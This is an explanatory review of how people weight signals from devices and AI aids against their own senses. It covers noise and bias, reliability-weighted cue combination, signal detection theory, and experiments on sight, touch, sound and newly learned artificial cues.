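# How people weight machine-supplied signals against their own perception

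## Machine signals and the senses: the basic ideas

People often judge a property of the world using both their own senses and a device that measures, describes or alters what they perceive. Psychologists call any signal that carries information about such a property a cue, and they have long studied how people combine cues from different senses, such as sight and touch. An aid is a device or AI system that supplies a further cue. People who use an aid also have to combine cues, but somebody built the aid, and somebody may be able to change its output.

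Suppose a person in fog has to judge the distance to a parked car 300 cm ahead. Their estimates by eye have a standard deviation of 10 cm. They also wear a headset that measures range, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. These numbers are illustrative and keep the arithmetic easy. The precision of real eyes and headsets varies with the distance, the light and the object.

### Noise, bias and reliability

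The standard deviations describe noise, which is the scatter of the estimates when the person looks at the same car repeatedly. One look might give 291 cm, the next 308, the next 297. Researchers usually model this scatter as a bell curve, in which about two thirds of the estimates fall within one standard deviation of their average. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is 100 for the eye and 25 for the headset. Reliability is one divided by the variance, so it is 0.01 for the eye and 0.04 for the headset. The headset is four times as reliable because its standard deviation is half as large.

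Bias is the difference between the average estimate and the truth. Suppose the factory set the headset's zero point wrongly, so that it reads 12 cm too far on average, with the same 5 cm of scatter. Its reliability is still 0.04 because its variance has not changed, although most people would call such a headset unreliable. Its typical error is now √(12² + 5²) = 13 cm, which is worse than the 10 cm of an unbiased eye.

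The two errors also differ in how a user could detect them. A user can detect noise from the readings alone, because they vary while the car stands still. Detecting a constant bias requires comparing the readings with another source, however many readings the user takes.

### Measuring a person's noise and bias

Experimenters usually ask people to compare two distances, because estimates in centimetres would depend partly on how good people are with centimetres. In *Learning new perceptual skills*, Scheller, Aston and colleagues (2026) showed 78 people a square twice in succession, at two simulated depths, and asked whether the second was closer or further than the first. One was always at the same reference depth, and the other was at one of 14 depths, from 10 cm nearer than the reference to 10 cm further. Each of the 14 came up 12 times for every cue or pair of cues. Participants got no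 feedback on individual answers during the tests.

The experimenter then plots the share of "further" answers against the true difference in depth. The result is an S-shaped line, the psychometric curve. At one end people almost never answer "further", at the other they almost always do, and where the two depths are equal they are guessing. For the car in fog the calculation runs as follows. Each answer compares two noisy estimates, and the noise of a difference between two such estimates is √2 times the noise of one: about 14.1 cm for the eye and 7.1 cm for the headset. That gives these shares of "further" answers for a person who uses only one of the two sources:

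| Second object, compared with the first | By eye alone | By headset reading alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm nearer | 8% | 0.2% |
| 10 cm nearer | 24% | 8% |
| Same distance | 50% | 50% |
| 10 cm further | 76% | 92% |
| 20 cm further | 92% | 99.8% |

The headset's curve is steeper, and the experimenter uses the steepness to measure noise. On a bell curve, 84% of values fall below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so the distance between the 50% and 84% points gives the noise of the comparison. For the eye, this distance is 14.1 cm, and dividing it by √2 recovers the original noise of 10 cm.

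Papers often report a "just noticeable difference" instead, but not all define it the same way. *Optimal integration of intraneural somatosensory feedback with visual information*, a single-case study of judgments of cylinder size, uses the distance from the 50% to the 84% point. *The prediction of visual stimuli influences auditory loudness discrimination* uses half the distance between the 25% and 75% points. For the same eye in the same fog, the first definition gives 14.1 cm and the second gives about 9.5 cm.

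Lapses of attention complicate the fit. On some trials people press the wrong button or miss the stimulus, so their answers have nothing to do with depth. These trials flatten the curve, and an experimenter who ignored them would underestimate how well people perceive depth. Scheller and colleagues therefore estimated a lapse rate for each person in each session and excluded the data of two people who lapsed on more than a tenth of trials.

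The midpoint of the curve is the depth that the person judges equal to the reference. Bias shifts the midpoint only if it affects the two objects differently. If fog makes every object look 12 cm too far away, the midpoint stays at zero difference. (Scheller and colleagues fixed it there for single-cue curves, reasoning that a departure would mean nothing.) To find the bias, the experimenter has to put one object in fog and the other in clear air. If the fogged car at 300 cm looks as far away as a car at 312 cm in clear air, the fog has added 12 cm to its apparent distance.

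A variant of the same method measures how much a person relies on each of two cues. Scheller and colleagues made the cues disagree slightly in the reference and agree in the comparison. In the fog example, the experimenter would quietly add 10 cm to the headset's reading of the reference car. The midpoint would not shift for a person who ignored the headset, and would shift by 10 cm for one who relied on it entirely. A 6 cm shift would mean a weight of 0.6 for the headset and 0.4 for the eye. The offset has to be small because people who notice a conflict are less likely to combine the cues.

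*The prediction of visual stimuli influences auditory loudness discrimination* points out that a midpoint can move because people have changed how they decide rather than what they perceive. For example, someone who answers "further" whenever they are in doubt shifts the whole curve sideways, even though nothing looks nearer or further away than before.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory is the standard way to separate these two things. In its simplest case, the person answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is an object in the fog. Each look gives some amount of evidence, and because of noise, an empty road sometimes gives quite a lot. The person answers yes when the evidence exceeds a certain strength, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the difference between the average evidence when an object is there and when it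 is not, measured in standard deviations.

Sensitivity and the criterion are both calculated from two observable rates. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, gave people an absorbing task, showed some of them an unexpected extra item, and asked everyone whether they had noticed anything unusual. In one experiment, 71% of those shown the item answered yes (hits), as did 7.2% of those not shown it (false alarms). A small correction, needed for cases where a count is zero, changes the 7.2% to 7.3% and leaves the hits at 71%. Each rate is then converted into a position on the bell curve, its z value, which is 0.55 for the hits and −1.45 for the false alarms. Sensitivity, d′, is the difference between the two z values, 0.55 − (−1.45) = 2.0. The criterion, c, is minus half their sum, or 0.45. A criterion of zero means no leaning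 either way, and a positive one means a leaning towards "no". With the same d′ and a neutral criterion, the same people would have had 84% hits and 16% false alarms.

Each participant answered only one such question, so the figures describe the pooled group, not any particular person. Still, because people leaned towards "no", their answers left out some usable evidence. In another of the experiments, people who had just denied noticing anything had to choose the side on which a red line had appeared, and 63.6% chose correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

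The same scale applies to judging distance. If one car is 10 cm farther away than another, that difference is one standard deviation of the eye's estimates in fog (d′ = 1) and two standard deviations of the headset's (d′ = 2).

### Four kinds of machine signal

The headset's range reading can reach the person in quite different forms, and the form settles how much the person can still check.

A headset's distance measurement could be recoded for another sense, for example as a tone whose pitch rises with distance, much like the new depth cue that Scheller and colleagues taught their participants. Similarly, LiveHaptics, a modification for Valve's Steam Controller, turns a computer's sound into vibration so that people with hearing loss can feel films, music and games (TechSpot, *Steam Controller mod converts PC audio to haptics*, 2026). A recoded measurement stays continuous, so people can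 test it. The person in the fog can step towards the car and listen for the pitch to fall, and a deaf player can match the rumble to an explosion on the screen. Neither can test the signal where no other sense reaches, as with footsteps off screen. An orderly signal can still be biased, since a headset that reads 12 cm too far produces a tone that falls just as smoothly.

The headset could instead draw an outline around the car, or show a picture with the fog removed. Aids like these alter or overlay what the person sees or hears. Meta's Ray-Ban Display glasses, released in 2025, have a display for one eye. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such products, describes these displays as a way to lay navigation cues and translated subtitles over the wearer's view. The wearer can compare an arrow with the street behind it, and the other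 eye has a view without the display, although an overlay can also cover part of the scene. A picture that replaces the whole view leaves less to compare, and the wearer has to take the headset off to learn what it changed. Similarly, glasses that amplify one speaker and suppress the rest leave the wearer with no record of what they removed.

The headset could instead beep whenever something is within 3 metres. This is a verdict, like an alarm or a box drawn around a suspicious spot on a scan. Yuan and colleagues describe a system for mines and building sites, by Baek and Choi, in which smart glasses and Bluetooth beacons warn workers when equipment comes dangerously close. A verdict leaves out most of the measurement. With 5 cm of noise, a car at 305 cm would set off the 3-metre beep on about one reading in six, and a car at 320 cm almost never would, but the beep sounds the same either way.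 The threshold is also a criterion, which the manufacturer chose. For aids that give verdicts, reliability is simply how often the verdict is right. Workers can catch a false alarm by turning round to look, but when a warning fails to come they have no reason to look, so misses are much harder to catch.

Finally, the headset could say, "There is a silver car parked ahead of you." Be My AI, a feature of the Be My Eyes app, describes blind people's photographs to them in this way. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 11 blind users in a laboratory session and then over ten days of ordinary life. During those ten days, the median exchange had about 10 words from the user and 160 from the app. The app tended to avoid guessing measurements and distances, even when one user asked it to guess the depth of some snow. A description can therefore be long and still omit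 the one quantity the person needs, and it seldom includes a measure of uncertainty such as a standard deviation.

A sighted person can compare a machine's description with the scene. A blind person can check it by touch, with another photograph or against general knowledge, which is sometimes enough. One participant rejected a reported expiry date of February 2024 on a bag of salad because the salad could not be that old. A few others accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing-machine knobs, which they had no easy way to check.

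Whatever form the signal takes, the person in the fog makes one judgment of where the car is, in which the machine's signal has a weight between 0 and 1. How much weight do people give the signal, and how much should they give it when they may not fully know the machine's noise, its bias or its maker's intentions?

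## Averaging two sources by their reliability

If the eye and the headset are both unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weights are 0.8 for the headset and 0.2 for the eye. The combined estimate then has a standard deviation of about 4.5 cm, lower than the headset's 5 cm, even though the eye is much less reliable.

### Deriving the weights

If the headset's weight is w, the eye's weight is 1 − w. For example, if the eye gives 290 cm on one look and the headset gives 302 cm, then with w = 0.8 the combined estimate is 0.8 × 302 + 0.2 × 290 = 299.6 cm. If each source is right on average, the combined estimate is also right on average for any w, because the weights add up to 1. The choice of w therefore affects only how much the combined estimates scatter.

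Multiplying an estimate by w multiplies its variance by w², and the variances of independent errors add. The headset's variance is 25 and the eye's is 100, so the variance of the combined estimate is 25w² + 100(1 − w)². A few values show how it behaves:

| Weight on the headset | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (headset only) | 25 | 5.0 cm |
| 0.9 | 21.25 | 4.6 cm |
| 0.8 | 20 | 4.5 cm |
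| 0.5 | 31.25 | 5.6 cm |
| 0 (eye only) | 100 | 10 cm |

The variance is lowest where its slope, 50w − 200(1 − w), equals zero, which happens at w = 0.8. Starting with all the weight on the headset, moving a tenth of it to the eye removes most of the variance that averaging can remove, because the two sources' errors partly cancel when they fall in opposite directions. An equal split gives a higher variance than using the headset alone.

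In general, if σ_E is the eye's standard deviation and σ_H is the headset's, the best weight for the headset is σ_E² / (σ_E² + σ_H²). Reliability is one divided by the variance, so this weight equals the headset's reliability divided by the sum of the two reliabilities, or 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8. Each source gets a weight in proportion to its reliability. With these weights, the variance of the average is σ_E²σ_H² / (σ_E² + σ_H²), or 20. The reliability of the best average is the sum of the two reliabilities, here 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, or 1/20. If the noise follows a bell curve, this average is also the distance that makes the two readings most probable, so psychologists often call the rule maximum-likelihood estimation.

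Combining two sources improves precision most when they are equally reliable. Two sources with 5 cm of noise each would give 3.5 cm together, an improvement by a factor of √2. If thicker fog doubled the eye's noise to 20 cm, the combined noise would be 4.85 cm, only 3% better than the headset alone. A poor second source can still be worth keeping for robustness, which Ernst (2006) also lists as a benefit, because when one estimate is missing or degraded, the other can take its place.

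### The cue-conflict method

Do people weight sources like this? Experimenters usually find out in five steps, which in the fog would go as follows.

1. They measure the noise of each source alone: 10 cm for the eye and 5 cm for the headset.
2. From these two numbers they predict the weights (0.2 and 0.8) and the noise with both sources (4.5 cm). Nothing is left to adjust afterwards, so the prediction can fail.
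3. They present both sources together and put a small gap between them in the reference car, say 295 cm to the eye and 305 cm on the headset. On other trials they reverse the gap, in random order, so that people's senses don't gradually adjust to it.
4. They read the headset's actual weight from the shift in the midpoint. A midpoint of 303 cm, eight tenths of the way from the eye's value to the headset's, means a weight of 0.8.
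5. They compare the steepness of the curve for both sources with the steepness for the better single source, to see whether precision has improved.

The gap between the two sources has to be small enough to go unnoticed but large enough that the shift it causes isn't lost in measurement error. *Experimentally disambiguating models of sensory cue integration* (Scarfe, 2022) cites published guidelines that recommend a gap of 1 to 1.5 just noticeable differences and no more than 2.

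### Sight and touch

Marc Ernst and Martin Banks published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2002. Four people judged which of two virtual raised bars was taller. They saw each bar in a mirror as a three-dimensional pattern of dots, and felt it between thumb and finger through two devices that pushed back on their fingertips. This let Ernst and Banks make the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 mm around an average of 55 mm. They also made the visual signal less reliable by scattering the dots in depth, using four levels from no scatter to a lot.

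People using touch alone could tell two bars apart, to the usual 84% criterion, when the heights differed by about 8.5%. People using sight alone needed a difference of about 4% with clean dots and about 20% with the most scattered dots. From these figures, the formula gives vision a weight of about 0.8 with clean dots and 0.15 with the most scattered ones. The measured weights closely matched the predicted ones, and the midpoint moved from the seen height towards the felt height as the scatter grew.

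The scatter changed randomly from trial to trial, so participants must have reset the weights within the one second they saw and felt each bar. When asked at the end, none of the four had noticed that sight and touch ever disagreed.

Ernst and Banks found that vision came close to dominating touch when the dots were clean, but that the reverse happened when the dots were badly scattered. On their account, people usually rely more on vision because it is usually more precise, and they rely more on touch when touch is more precise. Before their study, according to Scarfe, the prevailing view was that vision dominated touch when the two conflicted.

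### Sight and sound

A ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the puppet's mouth, which looks like another case of vision overruling a weaker sense. Alais and Burr (2004), in *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration*, tested whether vision's dominance would reverse here too. They presented a faint blob of light on a large screen for 15 milliseconds, a click whose apparent direction they controlled, or both at once. Observers judged which of two presentations was further to the left. When the light and click came together, observers had to imagine them as a single event, like a ball hitting the screen.

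The blobs came in several sizes. One observer, who did not know the experiment's purpose, located the smallest blob with about 1° of noise, the click with about 6° and the largest blob, which was 64° wide, with about 20°. By the formula, vision should have a weight of about 0.97 with the smallest blob and about 0.08 with the largest. Alais and Burr then moved the light and the click up to 5° each in opposite directions. With the smallest blob, observers placed the event where the light was. With the largest, they placed it where the click was. With medium-sized blobs, they placed it near the average of the two positions.

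It took an enormous blur for sound to outweigh vision because the clicks carried only one of the several cues people normally use to locate sounds, and observers located them about six times less precisely than natural sounds. Alais and Burr estimate that about 10° of blur would be enough with normal hearing. That is still severe, which would explain why hardly anyone notices the reversal in daily life.

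Alais and Burr also tested the gain in precision in six observers, using a blob that each located about as well as the click. The average noise of the two single cues was 1.425 times the noise with both cues, against a predicted ratio of 1.414. That match is impressive, but the average of two cues is easy to beat. Compared with each observer's better single cue, the gain was significant for the group (p = 0.01) but weak for individuals. They count two of the six observers as showing an individually significant gain, although only one of the p-values they list is below 0.05.

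### Averaging or switching

The gain in precision matters because averaging is not the only possible explanation for the shift in the midpoint. Someone could instead use the headset alone on 80% of looks and the eye alone on the other 20%. Over many trials, their average estimate would lie 80% of the way towards the headset, where averaging would also put it. If they used the headset more often as the fog thickened, they would appear to be reweighting the two sources perfectly.

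The scatter differs, however. When the sources agree on average, a person who switches has a variance of 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 100 = 40, which is a standard deviation of 6.3 cm. That is √2 times the 4.5 cm of averaging, and it is also worse than using the headset every time. Whatever the proportions, switching can't produce less noise than the better source, because every single estimate comes from one source or the other. Four strategies that a person in the fog might use compare like this:

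| Strategy | Average shift towards the headset when it differs from the eye by 10 cm | Noise when the two agree |
|---|---|---|
| Average by reliability | 8 cm | 4.5 cm |
| Average equally | 5 cm | 5.6 cm |
| Switch, using the headset 80% of the time | 8 cm | 6.3 cm |
| Use only the headset | 10 cm | 5 cm |

So an experimenter needs both measurements. The shift separates averaging from reliance on the better source, and the noise separates it from switching.

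Scheller and Nardini (2023), in *Correctly establishing evidence for cue combination via gains in sensory precision*, point out that the precision test can mislead if researchers average over people before comparing. Suppose half of a group have 5 cm of noise by eye and 10 cm by headset, the other half have the opposite, and everybody just uses their better source. With both sources available, everyone's noise is 5 cm. But the group's average is 7.5 cm for each source alone, so the group seems to have gained from having both, though nobody combined anything. In Scheller and Nardini's simulations, this error could raise the rate of false positives to as much as 100%. Comparing each person's result with their own better source, as Alais and Burr did, avoids the error. Scheller and Nardini found that most studies, including Ernst and Banks, had not done this.

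Scheller and colleagues used this stricter comparison in their depth experiment and found the gain for two familiar cues, the size of the square and the difference between the two eyes' views. As a group, people were more precise with both cues than with their better single cue, and their noise did not differ significantly from the predicted optimum. Individually, 52 of 70 people improved. Some of the other 18 may have been switching between cues, as Scheller and colleagues suggest, but the possible gain was small (about 16% for a person with the median ratio between the two cues' noise), so measurement error alone would make some people who do combine cues appear not to improve. Reweighting was more common than the gain, with 56 of 60 people relying less on the difference between the eyes' views when the experimenters made it noisier.

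### How firm is the evidence?

Scarfe argues that many experiments could not have distinguished averaging by reliability from rival strategies, even if people did average that way. He simulated observers who averaged by reliability, ran them through typical experiments, and counted how often their results could be statistically distinguished from those of people who used only their better cue. With four observers, about 150 trials per psychometric curve and one cue twice as noisy as the other, this happened roughly one time in four. The eye and the headset in the fog have the same noise ratio, so a standard experiment on that example would usually fail to show that participants were averaging. Switching was much easier to rule out, even with four observers.

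He applies the same reasoning to Ernst and Banks. At three of their four noise levels, one sense was so much better than the other that averaging the two predicts almost the same precision as using the better one alone. The predictions clearly differ only at the second-highest level, and the paper reports no statistical test of that difference. This is a fair criticism of the precision data, but it is less damaging to the experiment as a whole, because the measured weights shifted gradually from sight to touch, whereas people who used only their better sense would have switched abruptly.

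His second objection concerns how experimenters measure the noise of a single cue, on which every prediction depends. They often can't remove the other cue, so they hold it constant. Suppose someone measures the eye's noise with the headset still on, showing 300 cm for both cars. A person who keeps giving the headset a weight of 0.8 will respond to only a fifth of any difference the eye picks up, which flattens the psychometric curve and makes the eye look much noisier than it is. Scarfe's formula divides the true noise by the weight, so the eye's 10 cm becomes 50 cm and the headset's 5 cm becomes 6.25 cm, a ratio of 8 when the true ratio is 2. The formula leaves out the noise reduction from averaging. Including it gives about 22 cm and 5.6 cm, a ratio of 4, and the experimenter would still predict a weight of 0.94 for the headset instead of 0.8.

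Scheller and colleagues checked whether the constant cue had inflated the noise in their experiment. They tested 12 new people with the constant cue present and again with it removed or badly degraded, for example by having them view the squares with one eye. Removing or degrading the constant cue didn't reduce the noise, and the data favoured "no effect" by a factor of about seven for each cue. The problem therefore doesn't seem to have affected their experiment, but other experimenters would have to run the same check on theirs.

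The broadest challenge comes from Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, a review of how people's perceptual judgments fall short of the statistical ideal. They accept Ernst and Banks as a classic case of optimal combination but list many exceptions. In some studies, people combined the cues with the wrong weights. They treated vision as more reliable than it was when locating sounds and lights in depth, gave it too little weight when judging texture by sight and touch, and relied too much on their sense of balance to judge their direction of travel when the view was poor. In other studies, people did no better with two cues than with one. Children generally don't combine cues optimally until they are about ten. Rahnev and Denison suspect that the number of failures is higher than reported, since researchers in this field usually set out to find optimality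 and may play down results that lack it.

Some of these failures can be explained without rejecting the rule. Alais and Burr noted that in the depth experiment, where vision had too much weight, the gap between sight and sound always went in the same direction, so people's hearing may have adjusted to it during the experiment. Their own observers had also practised extensively with the clicks. In *Optimal multisensory decision-making in a reaction-time task*, people judged their direction of travel from vision and their sense of balance, and could answer whenever they liked. With the clearest visual motion, all but one were less precise with both cues than with vision alone. Rahnev and Denison read this as a sign that people were taking time into account as well as precision, and a person who answers sooner has collected less evidence. Noise that enters after the cues are combined, such as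 a wavering decision, would also keep people's variability above the predicted minimum even if their weights were perfect.

Explanations like these are among Rahnev and Denison's concerns, because a theorist with enough freedom to choose a person's goals and prior expectations can make almost any behaviour count as optimal. They want researchers to stop asking whether people are optimal and instead build models that predict what people do, testing the expectations, goals and noise separately. Alais and Burr (2019) still call the rule an excellent model of how the senses combine, once the senses are calibrated to each other.

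The two positions are closer than they sound. There is strong evidence that adults shift weight towards the more precise of two familiar cues, and fairly strong evidence that many of them become more precise by doing so. There is much weaker evidence that a particular person weights a particular pair of cues exactly right. The rule is still useful for someone wearing a headset, because it gives the weight the headset should get, which shows whether the person relies on it too much or too little.

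### What the rule takes for granted

The figure of 0.8 depends on conditions that experimenters arrange in the laboratory but that may not hold on the street. One is that the two sources' errors are independent. If the same patch of fog causes errors in both the headset's camera and the eye, averaging removes less noise than the formula predicts, and the best weights can change.

The rule also assumes that neither source is biased. It weights sources only by their scatter, so a headset that reads 12 cm too far still gets a weight of 0.8. The combined estimate is 9.6 cm too far on average. Its standard deviation is still 4.5 cm, but its typical error is √(20 + 9.6²) = 10.6 cm, slightly worse than the 10 cm of the unaided eye. The person's estimates are more consistent but less accurate, which Scarfe identifies as a general risk of averaging biased cues.

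The two sources must also be about the same thing. If the headset has locked on to a van behind the car, a weighted average of the two distances is useless, and a person who suspects this should stop averaging. The sources must also be in the same units. A headset reports centimetres, but few people perceive distance in centimetres, so the wearer has to convert the number into an impression of distance (or the reverse) before averaging, and the conversion may add noise.

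Finally, the person has to know how reliable each source is, or at least behave as if they did. Ernst and Banks suggested that the brain may not need to calculate this for the senses. A sharp view produces a narrow peak of activity among the neurons that respond to different heights, a blurred view produces a broad one, and multiplying the patterns from sight and touch would automatically favour the sense with the narrower peak. A number on a display has no such spread, so 302 cm looks the same whether it comes from a sensor with 5 cm of noise or one with 50 cm.

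## Learning to use an artificial sense

If the headset gives its range readings as a tone or a vibration instead of a number, the wearer has to learn by practice what the signal means. Engineers have built such devices since the 1960s. Sensory substitution devices turn information that people normally get through one sense into signals for another, such as camera images into touch. Sensory augmentation devices supply information that no human sense provides, such as the direction of magnetic north.

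### How the devices work

Every such device has a sensor, a rule for recoding what the sensor measures, and a stimulator that delivers the result to the body.

| Device | Sensor | Recoding | Stimulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach-y-Rita's chair | Television camera | Bright patch of the picture becomes vibration at the matching point | 400 vibrating pins against the back |
| The vOICe | Camera | Height becomes pitch, brightness becomes loudness, left-to-right position becomes time | Headphones |
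| Tongue display | Camera, usually on a pair of glasses | Brightness becomes strength of current at the matching point | Grid of electrodes on the tongue |
| Compass belt | Electronic compass | Direction of north becomes a position around the waist | Ring of vibrating motors |

The neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues described the chair in *Nature* in 1969. It was an old dentist's chair that turned images into touch, so a white cup on a dark table became a cup-shaped patch of vibration on the sitter's back. His group later moved the touch display to the tongue, which is very sensitive and always wet, so weak currents are enough. The engineer Peter Meijer published The vOICe (the capitals stand for "Oh, I see") in 1992. It turns pictures into sound, sweeping across each one from left to right in about a second, so a bright line that climbs to the right sounds like a rising tone.

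Unlike the other three, the compass belt adds a sense people never had. Researchers at the University of Osnabrück built the best-known version, called feelSpace. Only the motor nearest to north vibrates, so when the wearer turns left the vibration travels round the waist to the right.

### What trained users can do with them

The first six blind people to use Bach-y-Rita's chair learned to tell lines apart, then simple shapes, then everyday objects such as a telephone and a cup. In 2001, Eliana Sampaio, Stéphane Maris and Bach-y-Rita measured people's acuity with the tongue display. Untrained people averaged 20/860, meaning that at 20 feet they needed a letter large enough for a person with normal sight to read at 860 feet. Nine hours of practice doubled their acuity. Ella Striem-Amit and colleagues reported in 2012 that, after tens of hours of training with the vOICe, some people blind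 from birth did better than 20/400, the World Health Organization's threshold for blindness.

These tests are easier than navigating a street because they show one high-contrast letter at a time and have no time limit. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, while the chair had 400 pins, and the vOICe takes a second to convey each picture, which is too slow for traffic. Users can find a doorway or a cup on a bare table, but they fail with cluttered scenes and fast movement. In 2015 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the sale of BrainPort, a tongue display, as a supplement to a cane or guide dog.

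The compass belt is much easier to understand, but its benefits are harder to show. The blind participants in *Impact of a Vibrotactile Belt on Emotionally Challenging Everyday Situations* wore a belt with 16 motors, each covering 22.5°. From the first day, when they had to turn through a given angle, they were mostly off by less than 22.5°, so they had understood the signal. But their errors were about as small without the belt, because they already had their own methods, such as placing their feet at right angles. More motors would give finer directions, but the signal would take more effort to interpret.

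*Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies*, a study of long-term use of the feelSpace belt, tested whether wearers got better at finding their way back to a starting point. Their improvement after training was not statistically significant, although an earlier study with simpler routes had found a significant improvement. People who have worn the belt for some weeks report that their sense of space has changed, but this is self-report rather than measured performance.

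### Is the new signal averaged with the old senses?

Someone who can use a tone or a belt on its own may still fail to combine it with what they see. Researchers test whether people combine these cues the same way they do for sight and touch. A person who combines them should be more precise with both cues than with the better one alone, and should give a cue less weight when it becomes noisier.

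Negen, Wen and colleagues (2018), in *Bayes-Like Integration of a New Sensory Skill with Vision*, ran this test with a cue modelled on echolocation. Twelve people in virtual-reality headsets had to point to where a cartoon whale was hiding on a line that began 10 metres away. They heard a sound and then its echo, delayed by the time sound would take to reach the whale and return (57 milliseconds at 10 metres). They also saw a patch of bubbles, which was widest where the whale was most likely to be. A group without training could not use the echo, and did worse than if they had pointed at the middle of the line every time. The trained group learned to use it in two sessions of about an hour.

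With both cues, the variance of the trained group's answers was 16% lower than with the better single cue. This lowered the standard deviation by about 8%, compared with about 21% for the best possible average of the two cues. The gain persisted when Negen and colleagues changed the frequency of the sound and stopped giving feedback. When they made the bubbles more or less precise, all 12 people shifted weight in the right direction, without feedback on the trials that had both cues. A vibrating motor on the wrist gave similar results. This was surprising because some models of how the senses learn to work together had implied that a new cue would need about ten years of daily experience.

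Two hours of training may have mattered, because untrained people judged rotations less precisely with a belt than without one in *Bayesian Alternation during Tactile Augmentation* (Goeke, Planera and colleagues, 2016). Blindfolded participants were on a rotating platform, wearing a belt of 32 motors around the waist. As the platform turned one way, the vibration moved round the body the other way. Participants felt two rotations and said which was larger, using the platform alone, the belt alone or both. The 23 people in the analysis were most precise with the platform alone, less precise with both and least precise with the belt alone.

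Averaging by reliability cannot produce that result, so Goeke and colleagues compared it with other strategies. They scored each on how well it predicted people's precision with both cues, where 1 is as good as the noise in the data allows and higher scores are worse. Averaging scored 4.34. Always using the cue each person was more precise with scored 1.64, and alternating between the cues in proportion to their measured reliability scored 1.67. The best model, at 1.09, assumed that people alternated according to how intuitive, difficult and relevant each signal seemed to them, as rated in a questionnaire. People rated the belt as more relevant and more prominent than the rotation, although the belt was less precise.

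The experiment has a weakness, which shows in the questionnaire responses. In the platform condition, participants named counting time as their strategy in 38 of 69 sessions. Counting worked well because the platform nearly always turned at the same speed, so longer rotations were larger. With both cues present, participants named counting in only 12 sessions. The belt may therefore have hurt their performance by drawing them away from counting, and not only by competing with their sense of rotation. In either case, they used the vivid new signal more than its precision justified.

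Aston, Pattie and colleagues (2022), in *Newly learned shape–color associations show signatures of reliability-weighted averaging*, asked whether a learned cue changes what people see or only what they decide. They taught people to associate an oval's shape with its colour. For some, tall ovals were pinkish and wide ones greenish, and for others the reverse. Participants adjusted the colour of one patch to match another. If shape had become a cue to colour, matches should vary less when the adjusted patch was an oval of the right shape than when it was a square.

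Matches became steadier in both experiments, but only in the easier conditions, where the colour was clearest. The weight on shape was indistinguishable from zero in the first experiment and at most 0.04 in the second. A weight that small can't explain much, because under optimal averaging a new cue with weight w reduces the variance of the estimate by the same fraction w. A weight of 0.04 would lower the variance by 4% and the standard deviation by 2%. A simpler explanation for the steadier matches is that the colours of two patches are easier to compare when the patches have the same shape. The paper's title refers to "signatures" of averaging, a fair word for results that Aston and colleagues call weak in the first experiment.

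They also looked for two effects on perception itself. One was forced fusion, in which people can no longer keep the cues apart. They put shape and colour in conflict so that anyone who had fused the two would find it harder to tell patches apart, but participants showed no such difficulty. The other was the memory colour effect. People who adjust a picture of a banana until it looks grey make it slightly blue, because a grey banana looks a little yellow to them. Ovals with a learned colour produced a small shift in the opposite direction, which Aston and colleagues could not confidently explain.

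### Practice and weight

An hour or two of training may be too short for people to learn to combine a new signal with their own perception. In *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements*, Kristiansen, Scheller and colleagues (2025) began by showing that people combine familiar cues to weight. Thirty people judged which of two jars of sand was heavier by looking, by holding, or by both, and 24 were more precise with both than with their better single cue. The researchers then replaced the visible sand with printed lines whose angle indicated the weight. After about an hour's training, a new group of 30 gained nothing on average from having both cues. Sixteen did better with both and 14 did not, which is about what chance would give if nobody combined them.

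Six more people then trained for 12 hours over two weeks. This time Kristiansen and colleagues collected enough trials to judge each person separately. Before training, two of the six were already more precise with both cues. After training, one of them still had this benefit, the other had lost it, and a third person had gained it.

Training made five of the six people better at judging weight from the lines alone. By the end, the lines were everyone's better cue, on average nearly twice as precise as the feel of the jar, so combining the two could add little and any gain was harder to detect. The experiment shows that people can get much better at using a new signal without visibly improving at combining it with their own perception. But with six people and so small a possible gain, it can't rule out that long practice helps people combine the two.

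### An hour with a tone

The largest test of a new cue is the depth experiment by Scheller and colleagues, which gave each of its 78 participants two familiar cues and a new one. Participants could judge the depth of a square from its size, the difference between their two eyes' views, and the pitch of a tone. The tone was at 600 Hz when the square was at the distance of the screen, and its pitch changed by 1.5 hundredths of a semitone per centimetre. The largest difference tested, 10 cm, changed the pitch by only about 5 Hz. The pitch rose with distance for 36 people and fell for 42, so no natural link between pitch and distance could explain the results.

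Training took about an hour. Scheller and colleagues give its length as 336 trials in their introduction and 300 per condition in their methods. Participants saw the square move in depth while the tone changed with it, and learned after each answer whether they were right. They never practised with the tone alone. The tests followed in three further sessions within the same week. When analysing the new cue, Scheller and colleagues left out two people who had learned the rule backwards and ten who could not hear the pitch differences well enough.

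The new pair of cues, sight and tone, improved precision in 31 of 63 people, compared with 52 of 70 for the familiar pair. As a group, people using the new pair were no more precise with both cues than with the better cue alone. The possible gain was large enough to detect, since the group fell significantly short of the predicted optimum. Among the 17 people whose two cues were most evenly matched, and who therefore had the most to gain, eight improved.

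Of 63 people, 31 seemed to do better with both cues than with their better cue alone. Measurement error would have made up to about half look slightly better with both even if everyone had used only their better cue. Scheller and colleagues therefore tested people twice to see whether the same individuals gained each time. They rated stability from 0 (the differences between people are all noise) to 1 (the differences are perfectly stable). The precision of the pitch judgments alone scored 0.85. The gain from combining the tone with sight scored 0.21, and one of two significance tests for it narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.056).

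Scheller and colleagues conclude that some people consistently combined the new cue and others did not. People probably do differ in some stable way, but the reliability score for the gain was only 0.21, which means that about four fifths of its variation was not stable from one session to the other. The score for the familiar pair was hardly better, at 0.24, so both may be low because such small gains are hard to measure. The results also did not reveal a general talent for combining cues, because how much a person gained from the familiar pair hardly predicted how much they gained from the new one.

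When the experimenters made the depth signal from the two eyes noisier, however, 50 of 55 people gave more weight to the tone. The size of the shift matched the prediction, and people for whom the tone warranted more weight gave it more. After an hour of training, they took the tone's reliability into account much as they did for a cue they had used all their lives.

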